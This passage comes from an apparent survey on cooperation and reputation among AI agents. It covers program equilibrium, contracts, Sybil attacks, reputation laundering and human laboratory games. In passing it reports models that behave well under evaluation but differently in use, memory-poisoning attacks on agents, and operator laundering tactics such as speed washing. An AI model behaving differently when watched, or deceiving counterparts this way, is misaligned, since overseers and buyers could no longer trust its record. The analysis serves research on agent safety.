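| Delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperates directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defects directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and is better by 1 if the other agent delegates too. A selfish agent therefore risks nothing by delegating, even if it expects its partner to defect, but it has to trust the mediator to follow the published plan.

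The mediator needs to know only who has delegated. It does not have to judge anyone's work or collect money, but it must control the action itself. That is realistic in traffic, where, as Tewolde and colleagues note, drivers can let a navigation system choose their route. A mediator for proofreading would have to do the proofreading itself or be able to make the agents do it.

### Programs that read each other

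Agents that can read each other's code can also make conditional commitments without a third party acting for them. Each player chooses a program, which receives the other player's program as input and then picks an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called an equilibrium in the choice of programs a program equilibrium. The basic idea is older. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) credits McAfee with a program that cooperates if the other player's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects.

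If both agents in the running game submit this program, each copy finds that the two texts are identical and cooperates, so both agents get 2. If one agent submits a different program in the hope of getting 3, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the first agent gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by changing its program, even though they play only once and have no history. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support the same range of payoffs in a single round that the folk theorem establishes for patient players who meet repeatedly.

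Cooperating only when the opponent's source code matches one's own is a fragile rule. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs using this rule will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that instead look for a mathematical proof of how the opponent will behave, so they can cooperate with programs unlike themselves.

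*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard example, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. No opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because a proof of cooperation then guarantees cooperation.

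Less obviously, DupocBot can cooperate with a copy of itself, even though each copy seems to be waiting for proof that the other will act first. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of P existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that, if the limit is large enough, both copies find a proof and cooperate.

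Duclaux and colleagues note that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. Each agent also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Even that may not be enough for language-model agents, because an agent may be able to read another's harness easily but learn little from the model's weights about what it will do in a given case. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

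### Proposing a contract and dividing the gains

The contract in the running game had equal terms and two willing signatories. Suppose it takes effect only if both agents sign. An agent that signs gets 2 instead of 1 if the other also signs, and loses nothing if the other refuses. But if each expects the other to refuse, neither has anything to gain by signing. For this reason, universal defection remains an equilibrium under the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues study, although the language models they tested cooperated more under contracts than under any other arrangement.

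Letting each agent bind itself to payments without anyone else's consent does not always lead to efficient outcomes. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie found in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005) that this is true even when contracts cost nothing and everyone knows all the payoffs.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with two drivers heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2 respectively, the best total available. If the second swerves and the first goes straight, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both go straight, each loses 10. The first driver now commits to paying the second 20 if the first swerves and the second does not. This promise works as a threat, because it makes swerving so expensive for the first driver that he or she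 will certainly go straight, so the second has to swerve. The 20 is never paid, and the first driver gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

Something similar can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises from 3 to 3.5 and the rest of the running game stays the same. If each agent promises the other 1.5 for cooperating, neither gains by defecting, and both get 2. But one agent can do better by changing its promise before play, offering slightly more than 1.5 if both cooperate and slightly more than 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. Its partner still does best by cooperating, so the first agent can defect and keep almost 2.5, leaving its partner with little more than 1. Both agents have this option, but they can earn at most 4 together, so they cannot both get 2.5.

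With the original payoff of 3, the same manoeuvre yields just under 2, so it is not worth trying. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie as showing that unilateral payments will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That is true of the version with 3.5, but the payoffs in their own experiments are exactly at the boundary where cooperation is still possible.

Requiring consent removes this problem but gives power to whoever writes the contract. Suppose one agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Its partner gets 1 without a contract and will accept anything better. The proposer can therefore offer the contract with the payment of 2 and charge its partner a signing fee of just under 1. Both then cooperate, and the proposer gets almost 3 while its partner gets barely more than 1. The outcome is efficient because the proposer keeps nearly all of the gain and so benefits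 from making it as large as possible.

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) proved a far more general result of this kind in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their agents play Markov games, in which actions change the situation the agents face next, and can agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions fixed in advance. If every agent can observe the full situation and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, behaviour is socially optimal in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is stronger than the folk theorem, which allows both good and bad outcomes. However, the guarantee depends on how agents propose contracts, and can fail if several of them may do so.

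Haupt and colleagues also tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error. An earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), included a Prisoner's Dilemma with the running game's payoffs each reduced by 3, and a payment of 1.5 for defecting. Standard learning methods reached socially optimal behaviour once the agents could sign contracts. Other experiments simulated traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource. Learning with contracts is harder than one might expect from the theorem, because an agent has to discover which contracts are worth signing as well as how to act under each. The 2024 paper introduced a training method to help with this exploration. All of this work used agents trained for particular games and came before researchers began offering contracts to general-purpose language models.

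Geffner and colleagues have since returned to payments that agents promise unilaterally, and found a way to make them safe. Agents may commit only small, capped amounts in each round, and the commitment phase continues only if everybody agrees. In their example, two players choose between A and B. If both choose A, they get nothing, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3. Without promised payments, both choose A.

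With one round of promises, the first player has no reason to offer the second more than 1 for choosing B, the least that makes B worthwhile for the second player if the first also chooses it. The second player would then lose 2 and be worse off than before. If promises are capped at 1 per round, the first player can promise 1 in each of six rounds, so that when both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 3. If the first player stops early, the second ends the promise phase and both choose A. The cap ensures that no single round of promises can make the second player's threat to end the phase unworkable.

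Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the largest possible total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The procedure does not determine which division the players will choose, and each would prefer a larger share. They suggest a default, such as equal shares of the gain, for players who have not agreed on anything else.

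### When the contract runs out

Whoever writes the contract has to decide in advance what counts as defection. If a clause penalises an agent for returning no corrections, the agent can satisfy it by changing one comma. A clause that requires the work by midnight will penalise an agent whose partner sent a corrupted file. In the experiments of Haupt and colleagues, people had to design the contracts by hand, for games whose rules they knew completely. Haupt and colleagues prove that a richer range of contracts leads to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the situation, but someone still has to think of the relevant conditions.

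Singh anticipated part of this difficulty when he criticised traditional computer science for treating commitments as irrevocable. He argued that the terms for revoking a commitment matter as much as those for satisfying it. His group G can release a debtor when circumstances change, and serves as a court of appeal when the parties disagree. Such a judge can deal with the corrupted file, but it must use discretion, so its decisions are harder to predict than those of a program that pays out automatically. Agents that expect to meet again can also respond to conduct the contract doesn't cover by turning down the next job, whereas two disposable agents can rely only on the contract and whoever interprets it.

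## Cheap and changeable identities: the theoretical case against reputation for AI agents

An agent can turn down a partner that once cheated it only if it recognises that partner when it returns. In the reputation models described so far, recognition was guaranteed because a bad label stayed with the agent that had earned it. But the operator of an AI agent can often register a new name within seconds, register a thousand names, or keep one name and replace everything behind it. Economists and computer scientists worked out how easily replaced names affect reputation well before language models existed. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, go further and argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents as they are now built.

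### What free names cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a large population whose members come and go. In each round, random pairs of players play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the running game's payoffs, each reduced by 1. A share α of the players then leaves for good, and newcomers replace them. A player therefore lasts 1/α rounds on average, and 1 − α serves as the continuation probability δ. Everyone can look up the full history of every name but not who is behind it.

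If players cannot change names, a mild rule can sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect for one round against anyone who broke it. A defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if it is still playing, which has probability 1 − α. The rule therefore sustains cooperation when 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and still receive cooperation as a newcomer.

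If players responded to any defection by ending cooperation for everyone, a defector would gain nothing from a new name. But Friedman and Resnick add a small chance that a player defects by mistake, and in a large population this happens in almost every round, so cooperation would soon collapse. A convention that survives such mistakes is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with some probability *d*, which must be just high enough to make starting again under a new name unattractive.

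Take α = 0.1, so that players last ten rounds on average, and ignore the mistakes. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains 1. With probability 0.9 it is still in the population for the next round, where it has to start as a newcomer. There it meets a veteran with probability 0.9, and loses 2 if that veteran collects dues. Otherwise it meets another newcomer, from whom it could have gained 1 by collecting dues itself. Cheating does not pay if

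(1 − α) × *d* × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, or 0.9 × *d* × 1.9 ≥ 1,

which means that *d* must be at least 0.585. A newcomer can expect to lose about 1.05 in its first round and to recover half of that later from other newcomers. The average payoff per round is 1.947 in the units of the running game, compared with 2 under fixed names. In general, free names cost a share α/(2 − α) of the gain from cooperation, here about 5 per cent.

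Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better if α is below 0.3 and the population is large relative to the error rate. Veterans must expect enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. Exploiting newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap, since the veteran gains half of what the newcomer loses. More is wasted in a slow start, where newcomers play for low stakes until they have built up a record.

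The loss rises with turnover, reaching 14 per cent at α = 0.25. Above about α = 0.38 (an average life of 2.6 rounds), even if veterans exploited every newcomer they met, they would not deter cheating, whereas fixed names would support cooperation up to α = 0.5. Freely changeable names are therefore a serious problem in a disposable swarm but only a minor one in a society of lasting agents.

Charging for names would spare newcomers this treatment, but people value money differently. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, α is again 0.1, and a given sum matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee has to be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to stop rich players from cheating and then buying a new name. But a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 to a poor player, so poor players will stay away.

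Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary certifies exactly one pseudonym per person for a given marketplace. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it certify the pseudonym without seeing it. Nearly full cooperation returns when players refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks a certificate. But the intermediary must know that an applicant has not applied before, so the applicant needs another identity that is hard to duplicate, which people and companies have but agent instances lack.

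### Many names at once

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false accounts, for example to praise itself. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot prevent such attacks, except under what *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. A marketplace could, for instance, require applicants to solve a puzzle for each account, hard enough that one computer could not solve a hundred at once. But this would work only if all applicants had similar computing power and solved their puzzles at the same time.

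Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring formula can discount false accounts once they get in, leaving aside trivial formulas such as giving everybody the same score. A formula is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which account occupies which place in it. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, is symmetric.

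A symmetric formula lets a cheat gain a high score by creating fake accounts. Suppose ten translators rate one another, with A scoring highest and a cheat near the bottom. The cheat opens ten new accounts and has them rate one another in the same pattern. Nothing in the pattern distinguishes the forged network from the real one, so a symmetric formula must give the forged copy of A the same score as A. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), report a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric formula is safe even if the attacker can add only one account.

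An asymmetric formula gives some accounts special status, usually those the person asking already trusts. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008), in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of ten car dealers who all praise a gas guzzler. A buyer who trusts none of them is no more persuaded by ten than by one. The paper shows that untrusted parties can manipulate any score everyone has to agree on, but that some personalised scores are safe.

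One such formula, max-flow, treats ratings as pipes of different widths. A seller's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the buyer. An attacker can lay any number of pipes among its own accounts, but cannot widen the pipes that lead into them from honest accounts. The attacker may still rise in the ranking. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) class max-flow as safe against this too in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, but Loiseau does not. Loiseau seems to be right, because an account through which trust flows to a rival can cut off that flow and overtake the rival.

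Stannat and colleagues point out a larger gap. If an attacker's own account has earned a score of 10, each of a hundred false accounts behind it can also score 10. None of them outranks the attacker, but agents that decide separately how much to help each account may give a hundred times as much help as the attacker's honest work justified. A formula must therefore limit the combined score of all the false accounts.

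In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply personalised scores to payments between AI agents. A new seller earns a score with a given buyer if other customers of that buyer's existing suppliers have paid it. They prove that a fake seller's score cannot exceed what the attacker spends with those suppliers, however many accounts it opens. In a simulation based on real payment records, it cost \$8,259 to rank a fake seller first for all 813 buyers, compared with \$358 when the score only counted shared customers. The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's seller, and it does not cover sellers that earn a reputation and then abuse it. A new seller also has no score until some buyer risks paying it, so newcomers still start at a disadvantage.

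### The same name with different contents

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. An agent acts, and others judge its conduct and reward or punish it. Their judgments add up to a reputation, which determines how much people trust the agent and what work they give it, and that work leads to further conduct. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions the loop needs to function and four features of language-model agents that they believe break those conditions.

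| Condition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Past ratings apply to the agent now on offer | Swappable parts, copying |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Swappable parts, copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Swappable parts, fluid persona |
| Iteration | The same parties keep interacting | Swappable parts, fluid persona |
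| Observability | Others see the agent's conduct or get reliable reports of it | Swappable parts, fluid persona |
| Memory | Both the agent and the community keep records | Detachable memory, copying |
| Sanction sensitivity | A damaged reputation hurts the agent and changes its conduct | Detachable memory, copying |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and learn from it | Detachable memory, copying |

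People meet these conditions, they argue, because each person has a single body that persists, suffers and cannot be easily duplicated. An agent's operator can change its model, prompt, tools or notes and keep its name. Such changes can go unnoticed, which weakens the comparison with aircraft tail numbers often made in proposals to give agents permanent identifiers. An aircraft is physically stable and needs new certification after a modification.

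Hu and colleagues call a model's persona fluid because its character is a role that a prompt can replace and a long conversation can erode. They cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Other research found that some models behaved well under evaluation but differently in use, so even an accurate record may not be representative of an agent's conduct.

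An agent's memory is detachable because its weights are frozen and its operator can erase or edit its notes. Outsiders can also tamper with those notes. One attack planted false memories in agents with a 98.2 per cent success rate, using only ordinary queries. In a thought experiment that Hu and colleagues call a virtual jail, someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may well express remorse, but the lesson disappears when the context is reset. Copying makes punishment even less effective because an operator can delete a punished agent and start an identical one within seconds.

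According to Hu and colleagues, operators can exploit these features to launder a reputation in several ways. In config-swap laundering, the operator keeps a trusted name but puts a different model, prompt or set of tools behind it. Clean-slate laundering is whitewashing, in which the operator starts a fresh instance under a new name. In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and profits from the resemblance. In speed washing, an agent honestly completes many small jobs within hours and then cheats on a big one.

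Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personality states alternate. The score belongs to a name, but a different actor may be behind the name each time. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases, and an agent lacks even the single body that those patients have. Hu and colleagues think a reputation score for agents is worse than useless, because users will entrust more to highly rated agents, and people will blame a score for which nobody is responsible when they should blame the operator. They would rather constrain agents in advance, monitor them as they act and stop them automatically when they deviate.

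The formal results support this conclusion less strongly than Hu and colleagues suggest. They write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation "collapses" when names are free. Friedman and Resnick actually proved that newcomers have to pay dues, which causes a loss of about 5 per cent in the example above. Hu and colleagues also infer that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, but Cheng and Friedman ruled out only symmetric ones.

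### Firms, owners and operators

Firms have reputations even though they replace their staff, managers and suppliers, and their owners can sell them. The economist Steven Tadelis modelled a market in names in 1999. As Friedman and Resnick describe it, less skilled people can buy names from more skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In a model from 2000, Tadelis found that the prospect of selling a name keeps its owner honest even in the last round. The operator of an agent that is about to retire would have the same reason to do its last jobs well. But the sale has to be private, because customers who learned that the agent had a new owner would presumably discount its record, and the name would sell for less.

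Hu and colleagues reply that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on human beings. Shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. They thereby concede that an entity needs no body, feelings or fixed parts to have a reputation, as long as someone who controls its conduct loses out when its name loses value. An agent's operator fits that description, since it loses income when the agent loses orders and can change the agent's conduct by installing a better model or rewriting the prompt.

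Hu and colleagues accept this for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. They argue that holding the operator responsible will become harder as agents delegate to other agents, because the person nominally in charge will take the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case, an agent has no owner, as with abandoned programs that are still running or agents that other agents have started. Hu and colleagues believe that the web is moving in this direction. Their conclusion therefore depends on who owns agents and how closely the owners supervise them, not only on the nature of language models. Marketplaces and legislators can influence ownership, and Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal for "algorithmic corporations" that AI systems would run and humans would own, and that could hold property and be sued.

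The comparison with firms has limits. A firm usually takes months to replace its staff, and customers may hear about it, whereas an operator can replace the model between jobs. The operator may also be a shell company or a payment address created that morning, so attaching the reputation to the operator can leave it just as easy to abandon. An operator's record also mixes all its agents. Ramji and colleagues note that their scores become noisier when several agents share one payment address. A separate record for each agent is more informative, but also easier to discard.

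Hu and colleagues have better answers to the objection that progress in AI will solve the problem. More careful training may make a model's persona more stable, but the operator can still swap its parts, erase its memory and copy it. A model that kept learning from experience would be better able to remember a punishment, but its behavior would also keep changing, so its record would be less useful for predicting what it will do. They grant that human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person, reset one to an earlier state or secretly replace one with someone else.

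### Information without deterrence

Friedman and Resnick distinguish reputations that signal skill from those that motivate good performance. Hu and colleagues also recognise both functions, but their argument is much stronger against the second. They call reputation impossible when it is meant to reflect an agent's inner commitments, and "degraded" when it only predicts statistical regularities.

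How far do changes behind a name degrade the information? Suppose that half of all translation agents are careful and get 95 per cent of jobs right, while the rest are careless and get 60 per cent right. A buyer finds an agent that has done ten jobs, all of them well. If nothing has changed since, the agent is careful with a probability of 99 per cent. Now let *s* be the chance that the operator has since replaced it with a randomly chosen agent. The probability becomes

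0.99(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s*,

which is 94 per cent at *s* = 0.1 and just under 75 per cent at *s* = 0.5. The record loses value gradually and is never worse than no record. It can mislead if the operator makes the change in order to exploit it. If every replacement is careless, the second term disappears, and at *s* = 0.5 the probability is just under 50 per cent, slightly worse than for an agent with no record at all. The damage from config-swap laundering thus depends on how often operators make such changes and why, which theory alone cannot determine.

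Copying can even make records more informative. One human translator's record is weak evidence about another translator, but if a thousand instances run the same model with the same prompt and tools, a job done by any of them is evidence about all of them, so buyers can judge an instance that started a minute ago. They can judge an exact copy of a trusted agent in the same way, so fork laundering misleads them about the copy's conduct only if someone has altered the copy. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) similarly treats reputation as a way for agents to share what they have learned.

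Reputation needs only some of the eight conditions to work as a source of information. The record must refer to the system now running, past conduct must predict future conduct, and the reports must be reliable. Names can be easy to obtain as long as the scoring system resists Sybil attacks, because a cheat who discards a bad record still cannot fabricate a long good one. Speed washing is harder to deal with, because an agent's conduct in a thousand small jobs may be a poor guide to what it will do when much more is at stake. Buyers would have to give more weight to the value of past jobs than to their number.

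Deterrence will usually work through the operator, but it could also work on the agent itself. Hu and colleagues argue that frozen weights rule this out because the agent carries no expectations from one session to the next, but an agent can be deterred by punishment it has never experienced. Two grim-trigger players who never make mistakes cooperate forever without either being punished, because each can work out what would happen if it defected. A language model could reason the same way if the prompt for every job described how its conduct would affect later orders. Experiments are needed to test whether models respond to such information.

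### Deposits and proof of what is running

Hu and colleagues concede that large security deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. That is true of a deposit that covers everything a seller could gain by cheating, since it would deter cheating even if nobody kept a record. Smaller deposits can work together with a reputation. Suppose a seller could gain 50 by cheating on a job, buyers always discover cheating, and the seller's good name is worth 30 in future business. A deposit of just over 20 would keep the seller honest, whereas a newcomer with no name to lose would have to put up just over 50. The newcomer gets its money back if it does the work properly, so it doesn't have to accept being exploited, but it needs the money up front.

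The deposit has to match the gain from cheating on the largest job, or speed washing will still be profitable. Someone also has to decide when a seller forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick considered such bonds and noted that a plain entry fee needs no central authority to make this judgment.

Buyers cannot tell from a deposit whether an agent has changed since it earned its record. Hu and colleagues propose configuration binding, a cryptographic link between an agent's name and the model, prompt, tools and memory now running under it. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) similarly proposes that a change in the system behind an agent's advertised service should cancel the earlier evidence and force new checks. Hu and colleagues present configuration binding as part of an alternative to reputation,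 but it would also repair reputation by ensuring that a score refers to the configuration actually running. It would not show how that configuration will behave in an unfamiliar situation, or whether an attacker's message can hijack it.

Resets would also create newcomers. Suppose again that α = 0.1, and that each agent that stays has a one-in-ten chance per round of an update that wipes its record. The share of newcomers rises from 10 to 19 per cent, and by Friedman and Resnick's formula the loss doubles from about 5 to 10 per cent of the gain from cooperation. Honest operators would have a reason to put off improvements. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how fine-grained the binding should be. An agent's notes may change with every job, so counting them as part of the configuration would make the agent a permanent newcomer, while leaving them out would let an attacker plant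 false memories in them unnoticed.

The case against reputation therefore holds for an agent that has no accountable owner, has put up no deposit and offers no proof of what it is running. A bad rating would not deter cheating, and any good ratings might have been earned by a different program. Buyers would be better off releasing payment only after checking the work. Reputation can still deter cheating if the operator stands to lose money or future business and cannot easily take on a new identity. Even when deterrence is impossible, buyers can still learn from an agent's record as long as the agent has not changed much.

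## Evidence from people: laboratory games and online markets

Economists and biologists developed most of this theory to explain people and have spent decades testing it on them. In a laboratory, they can separately vary the chance of another round, the length of a memory or the contents of a public record. They have less control in real markets, but the traders there are spending their own money.

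### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters can't run an infinitely repeated game, so after each round a computer decides whether the same pair will play another, with a known probability δ of continuing. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, most of which used Prisoner's Dilemmas of this kind. The data cover 2,415 people, 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, and 157,170 choices. Participants played at least seven games in a row, usually with a new partner for each.

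People respond to δ, but they mostly have to learn to. The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game. In these games, the gain from exploiting a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector are both half as large as in the running game.

| Experience | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
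| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first repeated game, people cooperate only slightly more with a partner they will probably keep than with one they will probably never see again. The difference grows from about 13 percentage points in that game to about 61 by the fifteenth. This explains why the earliest experiments, in which people played only one repeated game under each condition, found little effect of repetition. A stateless agent remembers no earlier games, so it starts each one as a first-time player unless its training or instructions supply the experience.

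People often fail to cooperate even where cooperation is an equilibrium, although theorists often assume that they will. In the fifteenth game, 53 per cent of people began by cooperating where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 17 per cent where it was not. The 53 per cent is an average over very different games. In one game with δ = 0.75, cooperation was rare even though it was an equilibrium. A player who cooperated with a defector in that game lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained. The equilibrium condition, δ ≥ 1/2 in the running game, leaves out this loss because it assumes that the partner will cooperate.

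Suppose instead that an agent in the running game is unsure. It thinks that its partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.8, playing grim trigger yields 10 against the first kind of partner and 4 against the second (0 in the first round and 1 in each later round). Always defecting yields 7 and 5. Grim trigger therefore does better if

10p + 4(1 − p) > 7p + 5(1 − p), or p > 1/4.

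At δ = 0.6, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it is the better choice only if p exceeds 2/3. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant if it is the better choice at p = 1/2, which in the running game requires δ ≥ 2/3. At the start of the fifteenth game, 63 per cent of people cooperated where cooperation was risk-dominant and 20 per cent where it was not. Risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would cooperate, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only in games where cooperating is the better choice even for a player with very little confidence in the partner.

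Experience with other people also shifts this confidence. People whose last partner started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who was usually a stranger. A previous game that happened to last 15 rounds instead of 5 added about 6 points. Two populations that face the same rules can therefore end up cooperating at different rates because their early encounters differed. Operators may get more cooperation from agents by reducing what an agent loses when it cooperates on the first move and its partner doesn't than by promising a slightly longer relationship.

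People do not follow the theory of known endings closely either. In games of fixed length, they typically cooperate for a while and stop near the end. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that some experiments found more cooperation under random endings than under fixed ones of the same expected length, while others found no difference in average cooperation.

### Meeting again with and without a memory

In all those experiments, the players could see everything their partner had done to them, so the results cannot separate the effect of memory from that of meeting repeatedly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied memory alone in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. In their study, 368 students in groups of eight played 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the running game's payoffs. The computer paired the group at random in each round and hid the partner's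 identity. It then showed each player the pair's last *L* encounters, with *L* fixed between 0 and 4 for each group. A pair met about once in seven rounds, and players could recognise a partner only from the record on the screen.

At *L* = 0, the same people kept meeting each other without knowing it, and cooperation fell from about half to about 10 per cent. With even one remembered encounter, it eventually rose above half. Repeated meeting alone did not sustain cooperation, and this is close to a direct test of the case of the two stateless proofreaders who work together for a hundred nights.

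Cooperation was highest, at about 60 per cent over the second half of the game, when players saw two past encounters. It was significantly lower when they saw none or four. Ma and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. People are less likely to defect after a longer run of mutual cooperation, but a longer record also shows older defections, and people give a defection more weight than an act of help. In their fitted model, a conditional cooperator who sees a record with no defections helps with probability 0.70 if the record covers one encounter, 0.91 if it covers two and 0.99 if it covers four. If half of the partner's recorded moves were defections, the probability is 0.80 for two encounters and 0.76 for four.

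The evidence for the drop after two encounters is much weaker than the evidence for the jump from zero to one. Ma and colleagues report the peak as significant only against the two extremes. They also chose the model's two parameters to match the overall cooperation rates, so the good fit is only weak evidence for their explanation. The experiment cannot support their suggestion that human working memory may have stayed small because forgetting helped our ancestors to cooperate, since it varied only the text on the screen, not people's memory capacity. That design makes the results more relevant to AI agents, because an operator also controls an agent's history by changing the text it sees. Language models may still weigh old defections differently from students.

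### Helping strangers with a good record

The best-known test of image scoring on people is Wedekind and Milinski (2000), *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. Each donor saw all the recipient's earlier decisions as a donor, then chose whether to give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. The researchers told the students that the people they helped could not repay them. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had better records on average than those who did not.

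This shows that people use a stranger's record, but not which rule they use. Image scoring and standing both favour generous recipients. To separate the two, Milinski and colleagues (2001) placed in each group a player secretly told always to refuse help. Other players refused to help this person in turn. Under image scoring, they should then have received less help, whereas under standing they should have suffered no penalty. In 23 groups, they lost help almost as often as image scoring predicts. They also gave more to everyone else, as if they expected to need to make up for the refusal. Showing players how the recipient's own past recipients had behaved made no obvious difference, perhaps because everyone had watched all the rounds anyway.

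*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) seems at first to contradict this. In the experiment, 192 students played 14 rounds, never meeting the same person twice. Helping gave the recipient \$1.25 and cost the donor either \$0.25 or \$0.75. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew the recipient's last decision, and some also knew the previous decision of the person it affected. Donors with the most information gave the most at both costs. Knowing just the recipient's last decision clearly increased giving only at the higher cost.

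But the extra layer mostly affected how donors treated people who had helped. When help was expensive, donors gave to 66 per cent of those who had helped a generous person and 49 per cent of those who had helped an ungenerous one. Whether a refusal was deserved made little difference. Donors helped 32 per cent of people who had turned down an ungenerous person and 29 per cent of those who had turned down a generous one. When help was cheaper, the gap between these two kinds of refusers was larger, 75 against 50 per cent, but not statistically significant. Neither experiment therefore gives good evidence that people protect those who punish cheats, which is the feature the theory depends on most.

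Milinski thinks people prefer simple scores because they rarely have complete information. A single missing encounter can make it impossible to tell whether a refusal was justified, whereas a score of +15 hardly changes if a few encounters are missing. If he is right, agents with a complete registry could apply a better rule than people do.

Bolton and colleagues also found generosity that reputation cannot explain. In a game with a known last round, 75 per cent of donors who had no information gave when help was cheap, and 19 per cent gave when it was expensive. Donors who had just received help gave 71 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those who had not. Records therefore add to a willingness to help that people already have. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested showed no such willingness, so cooperation might depend more on a reputation system among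 agents than among people.

Passing on kindness differs from rewarding a good reputation, although researchers call both indirect reciprocity. Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2001), in *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity*, studied the first by adapting a trust game in which a donor sends money, the experimenter multiplies it and the receiver decides how much to give back. In one version the receiver could reward only someone other than the donor, and they asked whether donors would then send more or less. *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity*, which compares direct reciprocity with both indirect kinds, calls the findings of this and similar one-shot experiments generally inconclusive. Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013), in *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, later found that people pass on kindness as strongly as they return it.

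How someone treats others can also matter just as a clue to how they will treat you. In the experiments reported in *How Altruistic Is Indirect Reciprocity?*, workers who could see only a co-worker's wage worked harder when that wage was higher. Once they could see their own wage, the co-worker's wage had no effect. This supports treating reputation mainly as information. An agent with its own reliable record of a partner may have little use for others' reports.

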